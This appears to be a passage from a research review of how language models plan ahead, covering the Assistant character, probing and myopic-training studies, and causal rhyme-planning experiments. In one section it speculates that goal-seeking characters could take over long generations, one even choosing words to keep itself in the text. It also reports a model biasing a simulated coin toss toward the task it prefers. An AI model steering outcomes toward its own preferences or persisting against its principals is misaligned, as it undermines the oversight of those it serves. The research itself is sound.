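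Some evidence also comes from inside the network. Anthropic describes a direction in the activations, the "Assistant Axis", that separates the Assistant from other characters. A very similar direction exists in models that have had no post-training, where it is associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. Post-training therefore seems to select an existing region rather than build the character from nothing. Steering a post-trained model away from that region can make it behave as if it were not an AI assistant.

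A narrower starting range makes the character harder to change. Suppose the Assistant starts with a probability of 99% and another character with 1%. A token as unfavorable to the Assistant as "glass" was to plan A lowers the Assistant's probability only to 98.3%, whereas "glass" lowered plan A's from 50% to 36%. But ten such tokens in a row would lower the Assistant's probability to 27%. Marks and colleagues cite a similar finding, that certain conversations, such as emotional ones, can shift a model away from the Assistant region and make it behave less like the Assistant.

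The character alone doesn't determine the plan. The same helpful assistant could fix a program by rewriting it or by patching it, and an early sampled token may still determine which. A plan can also belong to the story rather than to a character. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility that a model writes the Assistant into a story in which a helpful character slowly becomes corrupt without ever intending to. Ruth is in the same position if she believes she will keep quiet but the story has been building toward her disclosure for three pages.

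They are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the trained network might have goals of its own and only act the part of the Assistant. At the other, it might have no goals beyond those of its characters. They also think the strictest version, in which fine-tuning only updates probabilities over characters, goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

### Whether long runs favor persistent characters

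If characters gain and lose probability as a text grows, some may be better at gaining it than others. Basic training doesn't correct a small bias that builds up only when a model continues its own output. If the model gives slightly too much probability to characters who have goals and keep the scene on themselves, their words make similar characters more likely in the next passage, and the bias compounds in a process similar to natural selection. After enough tokens, a prompt about a mild-mannered scientist might have turned into a text by a single determined agent. In the most alarming version of this argument, a character realizes that a language model is writing it and chooses its words to stay in the text.

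With exact probabilities and a temperature of 1, persistence gives a character no advantage on average. A determined character may have a distinctive way of speaking, so that each line in that style makes the character more likely and each line without it makes the character less likely. These effects cancel exactly, as they did for Ruth. The argument therefore works only if the sampling or the model departs from the formula.

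Marks and colleagues report one such departure that seems relevant. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a dice problem (heads), which it likes, or asked to plan the poisoning of a city's water (tails), which it strongly dislikes. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 variations, which also swapped heads and tails, the model systematically favored the outcome with the preferred task, while the version without post-training was typically near 50%. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had influenced an event that the Assistant had no control over. However, post-training caused this bias, and they didn't test whether it grows over a long run.

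A small bias toward brave Ruth also has to overcome the evidence in the text. Once timid Ruth is well established, the story mostly contains words that fit her, and each choice like the one between "handbag" and "glass" typically multiplies the odds on brave Ruth by about 0.83. To reverse this decline, the model would have to raise those odds by more than 20% at every such choice. A smaller bias makes the story settle on brave Ruth somewhat more often at the start, while the outcome is open, but it can't replace timid Ruth later.

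This protection is weaker if characters change gradually. A slightly more stubborn Ruth is hard to tell apart from the present one, so the text contains little evidence against her, and a small bias may be enough to produce her. The next small change then starts from her. The selection argument is most plausible in this form, but it needs a steady bias in one direction over thousands of tokens. The drift away from the Assistant in emotional conversations shows that characters can change during a conversation, but not that they become more persistent.

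It should be possible to test this directly by having a base model continue a few hundred mild openings for tens of thousands of tokens each at temperature 1, then comparing how often determined characters take over with how often they do in human texts that begin the same way. A base model would be the right choice because developers also train assistants to finish long tasks, and rewarding a model for finishing is a much simpler way to get a persistent character.

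## First tests for look-ahead, 2023 to 2025

Basic training scores a model's prediction of one token at a time and doesn't reward it for finishing anything. In a Transformer, however, this training also affects how useful earlier positions are to later ones, so it could lead the model to compute something at "handbag" that only the dinner scene will need.

The score for each token in the training text is its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. Training adds up the losses over a passage and computes the gradient, which gives how much a small change to each weight would change the total. Attention carries the activations at "handbag" to positions in the dinner scene, so the losses at those positions depend partly on what the network computed at "handbag". Training therefore adjusts the weights to make those activations more useful for predicting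 the tokens in the dinner scene.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as a sum over pairs of positions. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let θᵢ stand for the weights as the network uses them at position i. (The weights are the same everywhere, and the label only records where a change takes effect.) Then

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

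The terms with j = i train each position to predict its own next token. Those with j > i train it to help with predictions at later positions. Because a network has limited capacity, it may predict the next token slightly less accurately if this improves later predictions by more.

Basic training doesn't teach the network to choose words that make the rest of the text easier to predict, because a human has already written the passage and the network's prediction at one position has no effect on which token comes next. Later training, in which developers reward an assistant for its own finished answers, can teach it to choose words for their effect on the rest of the answer.

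### Reading a few tokens ahead

To find out whether a network has learned to look ahead, researchers examine its activations. They train a probe, which is a small classifier, to read a given piece of information out of those activations. They run the network on many texts, save the activations at one position in each, record what came later, and fit the probe to most of these pairs. Then they test the probe on the rest and compare its accuracy with a baseline, since a guess based on word frequencies will also be right some of the time.

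In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much the activations at a single token, in a single layer, reveal about the next four tokens in GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with 28 layers. Besides linear probes, they used the model itself as a decoder through activation patching, inserting activations from one run into another. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They moved the activations at "in" to the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether the model still continued with "New York City".

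The method worked best with the unrelated words replaced by ten positions of numbers trained to bring out whatever the activations contained. It then predicted the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline built from counts of word pairs. On names that span several tokens, accuracy was similar or slightly lower, at 44% for two tokens ahead, 42% for three and 37% for four. The middle layers were best for these predictions, while the immediate next token was easiest to read at the top of the network. The middle would be a convenient place for a latent plan, because later positions could still build on it in the remaining half of the layers.

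The slow decline with distance is less impressive than it looks. When Pal and colleagues tested the fourth token, the patched run had already received the three real tokens in between, which can make the next one easy to guess, as "New" does for "York". They also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable passages. The method worked mainly where the text was easy to predict. Accuracy at two tokens ahead was 95% where the model's confidence in its next token was at least 90%, but 26% where it was below 30%.

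### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations for why activations contain information about later tokens. Under pre-caching, the network computes something now that is useful only for later tokens. At "handbag", for instance, it might work out who will be sitting at the dinner table, although no nearby word depends on it. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, what the network computes for the current prediction also happens to help later. To predict the next few words, it works out that Ruth is hiding the letter, and the same result helps it predict the dinner scene.

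To separate the two, they trained networks without the gradient terms that have j > i. They call this myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier activations and can learn how best to read them, but their losses no longer influence what the network computes at the earlier positions. The myopia gap is the extra loss that a myopic network has compared with an ordinary one. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be small. (A theorem in the paper shows that the procedure does find a myopic solution, under mathematical conditions that real networks don't satisfy, so it supports the method without guaranteeing it.)

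They first built a task in which preparing ahead is clearly worthwhile. At each of 64 positions, a two-layer Transformer reads a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the right output is just xₙ. If it is on, the right output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The network doesn't need the sine of the current number at that number's position, because the sum there covers only earlier numbers. But if it computes each sine when the number arrives, it only has to add them later, instead of computing ten sines at once.

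The ordinary networks learned to prepare. Their loss, divided by p, was between 0.003 and 0.096 across four values of p, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic networks. A network that always answered zero would score 1.26. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the first layer of the ordinary networks. The probes couldn't have computed the sine themselves, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship. The ordinary networks prepared even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never needed.

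The effect was much smaller on human text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-weight design of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, so the myopic network gave the correct token about 11% less probability on a typical prediction. A network without access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the reduction in loss that comes from context.

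Another version read its earlier activations from the trained ordinary network and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary network's, which suggests that the ordinary network gives up very little accuracy on each next token to prepare for later ones. This small trade-off was visible at the start of a passage, where the myopic network did slightly better because it could devote all its computation to the next token. It soon fell behind.

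Wu and colleagues concluded that language models of this size mostly leave breadcrumbs. A breadcrumb can itself be a plan, so this doesn't show that the models don't plan, although it is sometimes read that way. If Ruth intends to speak at the dinner, she will probably avoid the nephew's questions in the next sentence, so representing her intention helps with the current prediction, and a model can learn to do it under myopic training. The myopia gap measures only preparation that has no immediate use. The 64-token passages were also too short for plans that cover pages.

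In Pythia, a family of open models, the gap grew steadily with size, from 70 million weights up to 2.8 billion, the largest tested. These networks started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training, because there was too little data to train the large ones from scratch. The experiment therefore partly measures how well a network adapts to losing gradients it used to have, and larger networks may simply have had more to lose. I still expect that the gap does grow with size, and since 2.8 billion weights is small by current standards, the GPT-2 result is weak evidence of how much today's models prepare.

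### A path that next-token training can miss

The gradient argument also depends on the network's inputs during training. In ordinary training, these are always the true earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argued that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to plan, and illustrated this with a path-finding task on a graph.

A small version has a center with five arms, each a chain of four nodes with random names. The prompt lists all the connections in a jumbled order and names a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the center to the goal. Only the first node is hard to choose, because nothing at the center distinguishes one arm from another. To choose it correctly, the model has to start at the goal and trace the connections back, which takes three lookups.

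Under teacher forcing, the network reads the correct first node before it predicts the second. It can then get the second, third and fourth nodes right by looking up which connection leads outward, without using the goal. Once it has learned this shortcut, it can pick the first node at random and still predict 80% of the tokens correctly in training. When it writes a path on its own, it reaches the goal only 20% of the time, because a wrong first node leads it down the wrong arm. The network has failed to learn how to choose the first node, which is a different problem from exposure bias, where errors come from reading unfamiliar text.

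The shortcut also removes the training signal that could have helped the network learn to trace back from the goal. The third node is one lookup from the goal, the second is two and the first is three, so the network could have learned to find them in that order. But it already predicts the second and third nodes from the true text, so their losses produce almost no gradient. Only the first node still has a loss, and tracing back just one or two steps doesn't improve that guess at all.

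When the network is trained to predict several tokens at once, it has to predict all four nodes at the center without reading any of them. The outward lookup no longer works, and tracing even one step back from the goal reduces the loss. This encourages the network to learn the trace but doesn't guarantee that it will. Writing the path backwards, which is a very simple form of written plan, would also help, because each token would then take only one lookup.

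The sine task had no such shortcut, since reading the true numbers didn't reveal their sines. Training encourages a model to prepare for a later token when that token would still be hard to predict from all the text before it. In a novel, "Ruth stood up" is harder to predict this way than the words that follow it, so training mainly encourages preparation for a small number of tokens.

### Features of a whole response

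By 2025, researchers were probing for properties of entire answers. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, used only the activations computed from the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained small neural networks as probes to predict six features of the coming response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution to a math problem
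- which of four animals would appear in a story
- which of five answers the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would be right

They tested eight open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, half of them trained as assistants. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated with the real ones, strongly in the assistants and more weakly in the base models. On the other four features, the probes beat chance, which was 25% for the animals, 20% for the five answers and 50% for the last two. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked, though less accurately, on another, such as a different set of math problems. Within each model family, the features were easier to read in larger models, up to 72 billion weights.

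However, chance is a weak baseline for these features. The models used greedy decoding, so the prompt fully determined the response, and much of the response can be guessed from the prompt without a model. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a capital city, and a hard medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. Comparisons with probes that read only the words of the prompt, or another model's activations, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the model's own plan. The animal is the most persuasive feature because a story prompt may fit all four animals equally well, though a phrase in the prompt might still suggest a rabbit.

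Dong and colleagues also applied the animal and answer-correctness probes at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that models begin with an overall plan, then concentrate on local wording, and finally represent the outcome more clearly as the text accumulates. But they had trained these probes on the prompt's activations, and the model may represent the same information differently halfway through a story. The dip also doesn't mean that the model lost the information, since it can still use the prompt's activations at later positions.

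When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models gave estimates that had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most of the assistants did only slightly better. Asking a model about its plan is therefore a poor substitute for using a probe, at least for length.

### Decoding the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover the text of the next paragraph from the activations at the paragraph break before it. Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion weights. In one method, they patched these activations into a copy of the model whose only input was a paragraph break, and let it write. In the other, they trained a linear probe to convert the activations into a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate program turned into text. They then measured how similar each result was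 to the paragraph the original model had written, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.20 |
| Empty context with patched activations | 0.43 |
| Empty context plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 |
| Model rewriting the paragraph from the full context | 0.82 |
| Real paragraph summarized and decoded again | 0.94 |

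So the activations at the break were about as informative as the first five tokens. They revealed the topic better than the details. Another language model, acting as judge, found that 76% of the probe's paragraphs were at least in a related field, compared with 4% for the empty context. Only 3% of the probe's paragraphs shared details backed by some supporting facts. The patched copy matched the topic less often, at 43%, but matched details at that level more often, at 15%. Rewriting from the full context matched them 79% of the time.

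An empty context is an easy baseline to beat because it contains no information about the document. Another paragraph from the same article would be a stricter baseline, because it would share much of the topic without containing any plan for this paragraph. The gap between 0.55 and 0.82 is more informative. At the break, these methods could not recover most of what the full context determines about the next paragraph, either because the information was spread over many positions or because the model hadn't worked it out yet.

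Pochinkov and colleagues found evidence that Gemma-2-9B forms its plan for a paragraph when it gets there, and they describe the model as fairly myopic. They patched activations from just before, at and just after the break between paragraphs on different topics. Across 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In a related test, the prompt had named both topics, so the model could look up the second when it needed it and didn't need to keep it active while writing about the first. An attempt to decode the outline of a whole document from the end of the prompt mostly recovered the general subject, and only 24% of the decoded outlines shared even minimal details with the real one.

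### Predictable without a plan

Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as present when information about coming text can be decoded before the model writes it. This definition is testable but too broad. For example, if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe at "0" can predict the 6 with perfect accuracy, yet the network may only be adding two to the last number each time. In that case, it never needs to represent the 6 in advance, and the 6 has no influence on how it writes the 2 and the 4.

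The same applies to Ruth. When a character finds a forged will, the story often ends with a disclosure, so a probe trained on such stories could learn to predict one from any activations that represent the will. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the activations in principle determine the whole text so far, so a powerful enough probe could recover the story and infer the likely ending itself. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Simple probes reduce it because they can compute less themselves. When a simple probe succeeds, the information is at least in a form the network could easily use, though the network may not use it.

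Patching shows more than probing because the activations change what the model writes. But in these experiments, the model receiving them had almost no other context. With the whole story in context, it may not use the same information at "handbag" and may instead infer Ruth's intention again from the text.

A direct test has to intervene while the model writes normally. If researchers remove the representation of the 6 at "0" and the model still writes 6, it either wasn't using that information or recomputed it. If they replace it with a representation of 8 and the model changes its intermediate numbers to arrive at 8, the representation was acting as a plan. No experiment in this section did this for a later word in running text. The experiments showed that some information about later text is readable early, and that small models can learn to prepare it. Causal tests on rhymes in 2025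 have largely superseded them as evidence of planning, and Pochinkov and colleagues themselves count those tests among the strongest evidence available.

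## The planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 23 open models

A rhyming couplet is a convenient place to look for a plan because the first line restricts the last word of the second but not the words before it. If the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the second should end in something like "rabbit" or "habit". Researchers therefore know where the planned word will come, and roughly what it will be, before the model starts the second line. In Ruth's story, by contrast, nobody can say in advance which token will begin her disclosure.

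A model could improvise the second line, writing anything sensible and choosing a rhyme only at the end. That often works, but the earlier words may leave no suitable rhyme. After "His hunger was like a starving", very few words both rhyme with "grab it" and make sense, so a model that got that far without planning a rhyme would be lucky to find one. Alternatively, the model could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it.

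*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model forms an early representation of a word or idea that it will write later. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose words that lead up to the planned word or idea. With forward planning alone, the last word would rhyme, but the earlier words in the line wouldn't lead up to it. A convincing experiment therefore has to show that changing the early representation changes both the last word and the words leading up to it.

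### The carrot couplet

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the carrot line to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. Under greedy decoding, it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected to find that the model improvised its rhymes.

A single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things. Their method, circuit tracing, addresses this by training a substitute for part of Haiku that imitates its computations with 30 million features, few of which are active at any one time. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as a word, a sound or a topic. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the output, then draw the main links as a graph. The substitute matches Haiku only approximately,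 so each link is a hypothesis. To test a link, they strengthen or weaken its features in Haiku itself and see what the model writes.

The choice of "rabbit" can be traced back to the line break between the two lines. There, before the second line had begun, features for the sound of "it" activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate-word features then made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the second line.

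When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If the model had chosen its rhyme only at the end, the words "like a starving" would have stayed. The graph for "like" also contained the "rabbit" features, which promoted other features that typically come before a comparison. So the planned word influenced the middle of the line as well as its end, which is the causal evidence that the earlier probing experiments lacked.

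Two candidates were active at once, which fits the idea that a model averages over plans until the words it has written, such as "like a starving", make one plan more likely.

Lindsey and colleagues also tried endings that didn't fit. They took a "green" feature from a separate poem and added either that or the "rabbit" feature in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended with the word they had added. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and Haiku originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes, but both lead sensibly to their last word. Other lines are less graceful, such as one about a robot "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a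 timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

Adding a feature shows that Haiku can write toward a planned word supplied by someone else. Only the suppression experiments show that it was using its own plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the 30 million features may not include the right ones, or that the model may not always plan. They also estimate that circuit tracing gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample. The carrot couplet is strong evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but we can infer little from it about how often Haiku does so.

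Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because Haiku's weights are private. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) adds that the paper gives no figure for how strongly the researchers steered the model. Anthropic has since seen the same plan in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the translations for a couplet mention "rabbit" as the intended rhyme before the model writes it. Like a probe, this method can pick up information that has no effect on what the model writes.

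### Steering toward a sound

Maar and colleagues wanted a test that anyone could run on an open model. They used 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, each with 1 to 32 billion weights. Nearly all came in two versions, a base model and one trained further to follow instructions.

Instead of single words they worked with rhyme families, such as all the words that rhyme with "brick". They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each of ten families, and used 85 of them to compute steering vectors and the other 20 as tests. To steer from "-ick" to "-ain", they recorded the activations at the end of every training line and took the difference of the averages:

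v = 1.5 × (average over "-ain" lines − average over "-ick" lines)

Averaging should remove most of what is particular to one line and keep what the family has in common. They found that 1.5 worked more reliably than 1, perhaps because it makes up for imprecision in the averages. They added v to the activations at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line normally. For each model and pair of families, they kept the layer and position that worked best, so the results look slightly better than they would have with an arbitrary choice.

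The researchers sampled 50 versions of the second line for each of the 20 test lines, 1,000 in all. Without steering, larger models rhymed more often than smaller ones, and instruction-trained models more often than base models. With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one. The rate fell substantially only for two models that were already poor at rhyming, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. In one example, the researchers used vectors from a different method to steer Gemma 2 9B toward "-ight" after a first line ending in "weep", and 832 of 1,000 lines ended in the target rhyme.

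The words before the rhyme changed too. The table shows four couplets by Gemma 2 9B, each broken at a point where steering changed the model's preferred continuation.

| Start of the second line | Ending without steering | Ending with steering |
|---|---|---|
| And stood for years, enduring | every trick | sun and rain |
| Now he's laid upon the floor, | in vain | quite sick |
| Soaring above | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light |
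| Echoing whispers of legends, though the | day and the night | the ages they sing |

Most of this change passed through two attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier positions. Maar and colleagues ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from the steered run. This recovered 59% to 93% of the shift in the model's preference between the two endings. The heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affected the prediction only at certain points, usually late in the second line.

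### Taking the first line away

Steering a model to a different rhyme is weak evidence of planning by itself. A model without a plan can still rhyme by using the sound at the end of the first line when it generates the rhyming word. If an experimenter has replaced the representation of "brick" there with that of "rain", this model will also rhyme with "rain", and steering would appear to have changed a plan that never existed.

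The regeneration test deals with this objection by checking whether the body of the line already leads to the rhyme. It has three steps.

1. The model writes a second line, for example "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
2. The experimenters delete the first line and the word "trick", so nothing indicates that the text was part of a rhyme.
3. The model supplies a new last word, and they count how often it belongs to the "-ick" family.

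In all 23 models, "-ick" words were more common here than after lines from other couplets, which wouldn't be expected if the model had written the line without regard to the rhyme. Lines a model wrote under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as its ordinary lines led to the original one. The first line was the same with and without steering, so its subject can't explain why the body of the second line changed.

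The steering vector could have carried meaning as well as sound. Words that rhyme with "rain" include "pain", "train" and "stain", and their average may contain some of their meaning. The vector could then push the second line toward bad weather, and such a line is quite likely to end in "rain" whether or not the model planned a rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that steering improved when the training lines used a balanced range of words. This balance should also reduce the problem. Repeating the test with words that share a meaning but not a sound would show how much of the effect remains.

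Steering toward one particular word worked less well. Steering the models toward "light" or "night" in a line where both would rhyme changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suspect that planning for specific words emerges in larger models such as Haiku.

### "A" or "an"

An English speaker who says "an" has usually already chosen a noun, or at least its first sound. Maar and colleagues used this in a second test with 20 nouns, half of which begin with a vowel. The answer to a question such as "What large mammal is endangered?" could be "an elephant" or "a whale". They computed a steering vector from other questions that suggest one noun or the other and added it near the end of this one, before the answer began.

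Steering toward "whale" made that answer and the article "a" more common, and "an" less common. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. The nouns were harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one animal, steering toward the other animal produced its name much less often than a question about it would have. Maar and colleagues think the model spreads its planned answer over several positions and layers, so changing it at one of them leaves the rest in place.

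The article comes so soon after the question that the vector could contain a preference for "a" without representing "whale". A small follow-up with Gemma 3 27B addresses a similar worry. The model read that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had to complete "Now there" with "are 3". Steering toward the answer 1 changed the verb to "is" in 93% of runs and the number to 1 in 58%. When the experimenters typed "is" themselves, the model never continued with 1, so the vector must have carried something about the number itself. This was the most favorable question, though, and on average steering changed the number in no more than 9% of cases.

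### How universal the mechanism is

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning, their term for a plan held in the activations, is a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion or more weights. "Universal" here means every model they tested, from three developers. In the regeneration test, it means only that each model's rate was above chance, which is a low bar. They say the evidence is weaker in the smaller models.

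Differences between models are also harder to interpret than the finding that steering works at all. Jacopin computed such vectors for several models, and their lengths ranged from 4.0 in a Llama model with 1 billion weights to 116.1 in a Gemma model with 2 billion, so multiplying both by 1.5 doesn't push the two models equally. At a fixed layer, steering cut one Llama model's rhyme rate from 60% to 30%, while it raised the rate of Gemma 2 2B by 20 percentage points. These results are a good reason not to rank models by how well they respond to steering. They don't refute Maar and colleagues, who chose the best layer for each model, and a long vector doesn't necessarily have a strong effect in a model whose activations are all large.

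*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning, which requires a representation that causes both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. By this definition, some models plan the choice between "a" and "an", and many identify a rhyme early, but even large ones "seldom plan far ahead" in couplets.

The claim is well supported if planning means only that the required rhyme influences some of the words before it. There is little good evidence that the open models share Haiku's more interesting ability to select a particular word before the line begins. A model with 1 billion weights may steer its line toward the sound "-ight" but not select between "light" and "night" until the last word.

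### Uneven planning in Gemma 2 2B

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the original carrot line to the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion weights. The model answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

The researchers looked for features similar to Haiku's, and counted one as part of a plan only if it promoted a word that the model would write later. Weakening the feature also had to change the next token and at least one token on the way to that word, and remove the word from the text. A feature that promotes "habit" but matters only immediately before that word is a sign of improvisation. They set aside cases where the word was already in the prompt or where weakening the feature produced nonsense.

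No feature in the carrot couplet met both conditions at any point in the line. Some of the features behind "habit" represented sounds and others represented compulsion, as in "had to grab", and they seem to have combined only at the end. That would explain the slightly odd phrase "a crunchy habit". But the test covers only plans for particular words. A plan for any word ending in "-it" could shape the line without meeting the first condition, so this result is compatible with the successful steering of similarly small models.

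The results differed for short programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues took 60 tasks that the model could solve and found that it planned in some and improvised in others, sometimes switching between the two from one token to the next. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. This requires an extra instruction containing the number 1, because Python counts from zero. When the model was about to write the comma that introduces the instruction, a feature was already promoting the 1. After the researchers weakened that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

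Another of their examples is less convincing. The task asks for a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, and the formula contains n + 2. They trace the plan for the 2 to a feature in the network's lowest layer, at the word "find" near the beginning of the prompt. The prompt has probably not mentioned tetrahedral numbers by that point. Weakening the feature did make the model abandon the formula, but it more likely disturbed something general that the model needs for such tasks. So even if weakening a feature removes a word from the output, that doesn't prove the feature represented a plan to write it.

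Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-trained model with its base version. The base model also consistently succeeded on tasks that the instruction-trained model solved by improvising. It did worse on tasks that involved planning, though it still planned to some extent. They conclude that instruction training refines an ability the base model already has. Maar and colleagues likewise found that instruction-trained models scored higher on most measures of rhyme planning. This would be expected if training on whole answers rewards preparation.

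### One line ahead

All of these plans are short. In the couplets that open models completed in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), the rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break. The 1 in the sorting program came also eight tokens after the comma. In the four couplets by Gemma 2 9B, steering changed only the last two to five words. Ruth's dinner is about a thousand tokens from her handbag, more than a hundred times as far as "rabbit" is from the line break.

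Couplets are also unusually favorable for planning. The form makes it predictable when the rhyme will be needed, and the sound to match stays in the text, where the model can attend to it from later positions. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui could not predict the eighth token ahead from the activations any better than from word frequencies, so even a plan of this length seems to depend on a task that calls for one.

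A longer text doesn't necessarily need a longer latent plan. A model could write a forty-line poem with forty short plans, using the text so far to form each one at a line break and dropping it a line later. It could write Ruth's three pages the same way, inferring her intention again from the text at each new sentence.

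## Whether the plan is stored or looked up again

A model writing a couplet could work out the rhyme at the line break and store it there for later positions to read. It could also wait until it needs the rhyme, then look back at the last word of the first line, which is still in the text. Both methods produce rhyming couplets. Steering at the last word of the first line doesn't show which method the model uses, because a change there affects the second line either way.

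The same question applies to Ruth's dinner scene. The model may have stored her intention at "handbag", or it may infer it again later. Attention reads earlier activations in both cases, but the cases differ in whether those activations already represent the disclosure or only the facts that make it likely.

### The accountant and the article

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, first studied a plan only two words long. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the choice of article again depends on the noun. They tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on 458 such descriptions. Only 105 required "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, and they therefore scored the two articles separately.

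Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. The two smallest never wrote "an", the models with 4 and 8 billion weights sometimes did, and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. A few of the misses may reflect a different plan, since "a bookkeeper" also handles financial records.

A second task has no such loophole. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the right continuation is "is 1". Smaller models could work out the answer but did not choose the verb to match it, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The model with 8 billion weights made no mistakes on this task, so the threshold of 14 billion is specific to one task and does not apply to planning in general.

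To find the cause of a correct "an", Hanna and Ameisen used the circuit-tracing method from the Haiku study. At the word "is", before the article, the largest model had an active feature for "accountant". This feature activated others that promote "an". They then changed the features for the planned noun in two ways:

- Where a model had answered correctly, they set these features to zero, and it wrote "an" less often.
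- Where it had answered wrongly, they multiplied them by five, and it wrote "an" far more often, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default and requires no plan. Multiplying randomly chosen features by five didn't help.

The "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features, so that the planned noun could influence the article only directly. The effects became much weaker, and amplification now hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through the intermediate features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that explanation is implausible for "is 1 dog".

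The mid-sized models seem to have the same mechanism but don't use it reliably. When they failed to write "an", far fewer features for the noun were active than when they succeeded.

### Fetching the rhyme late

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan, but the same models planned much less in advance. Hanna and Ameisen had each model complete couplets from 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model's couplets rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if only the vowels had to match. They then traced how the models arrived at the final word in couplets that rhymed, such as "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models usually did this as follows.

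1. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan for its ending.
2. Later in the line, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line.
4. Attention brings the features for the sound "-ayed" forward from there, and they make "laid" more likely.

The model keeps no separate record of the rhyme while it writes "Hope flickers where", and looks up the sound when the line is about to end.

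Hanna and Ameisen also steered the rhyme by changing features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added features for another couplet's sound at seven times their usual strength. In the larger models, up to about 40% of the second lines then ended in the new rhyme, a moderate success rate given that these models rhyme only about 60% of the time without steering. This shows that the sound features cause the rhyme, which counts as forward planning.

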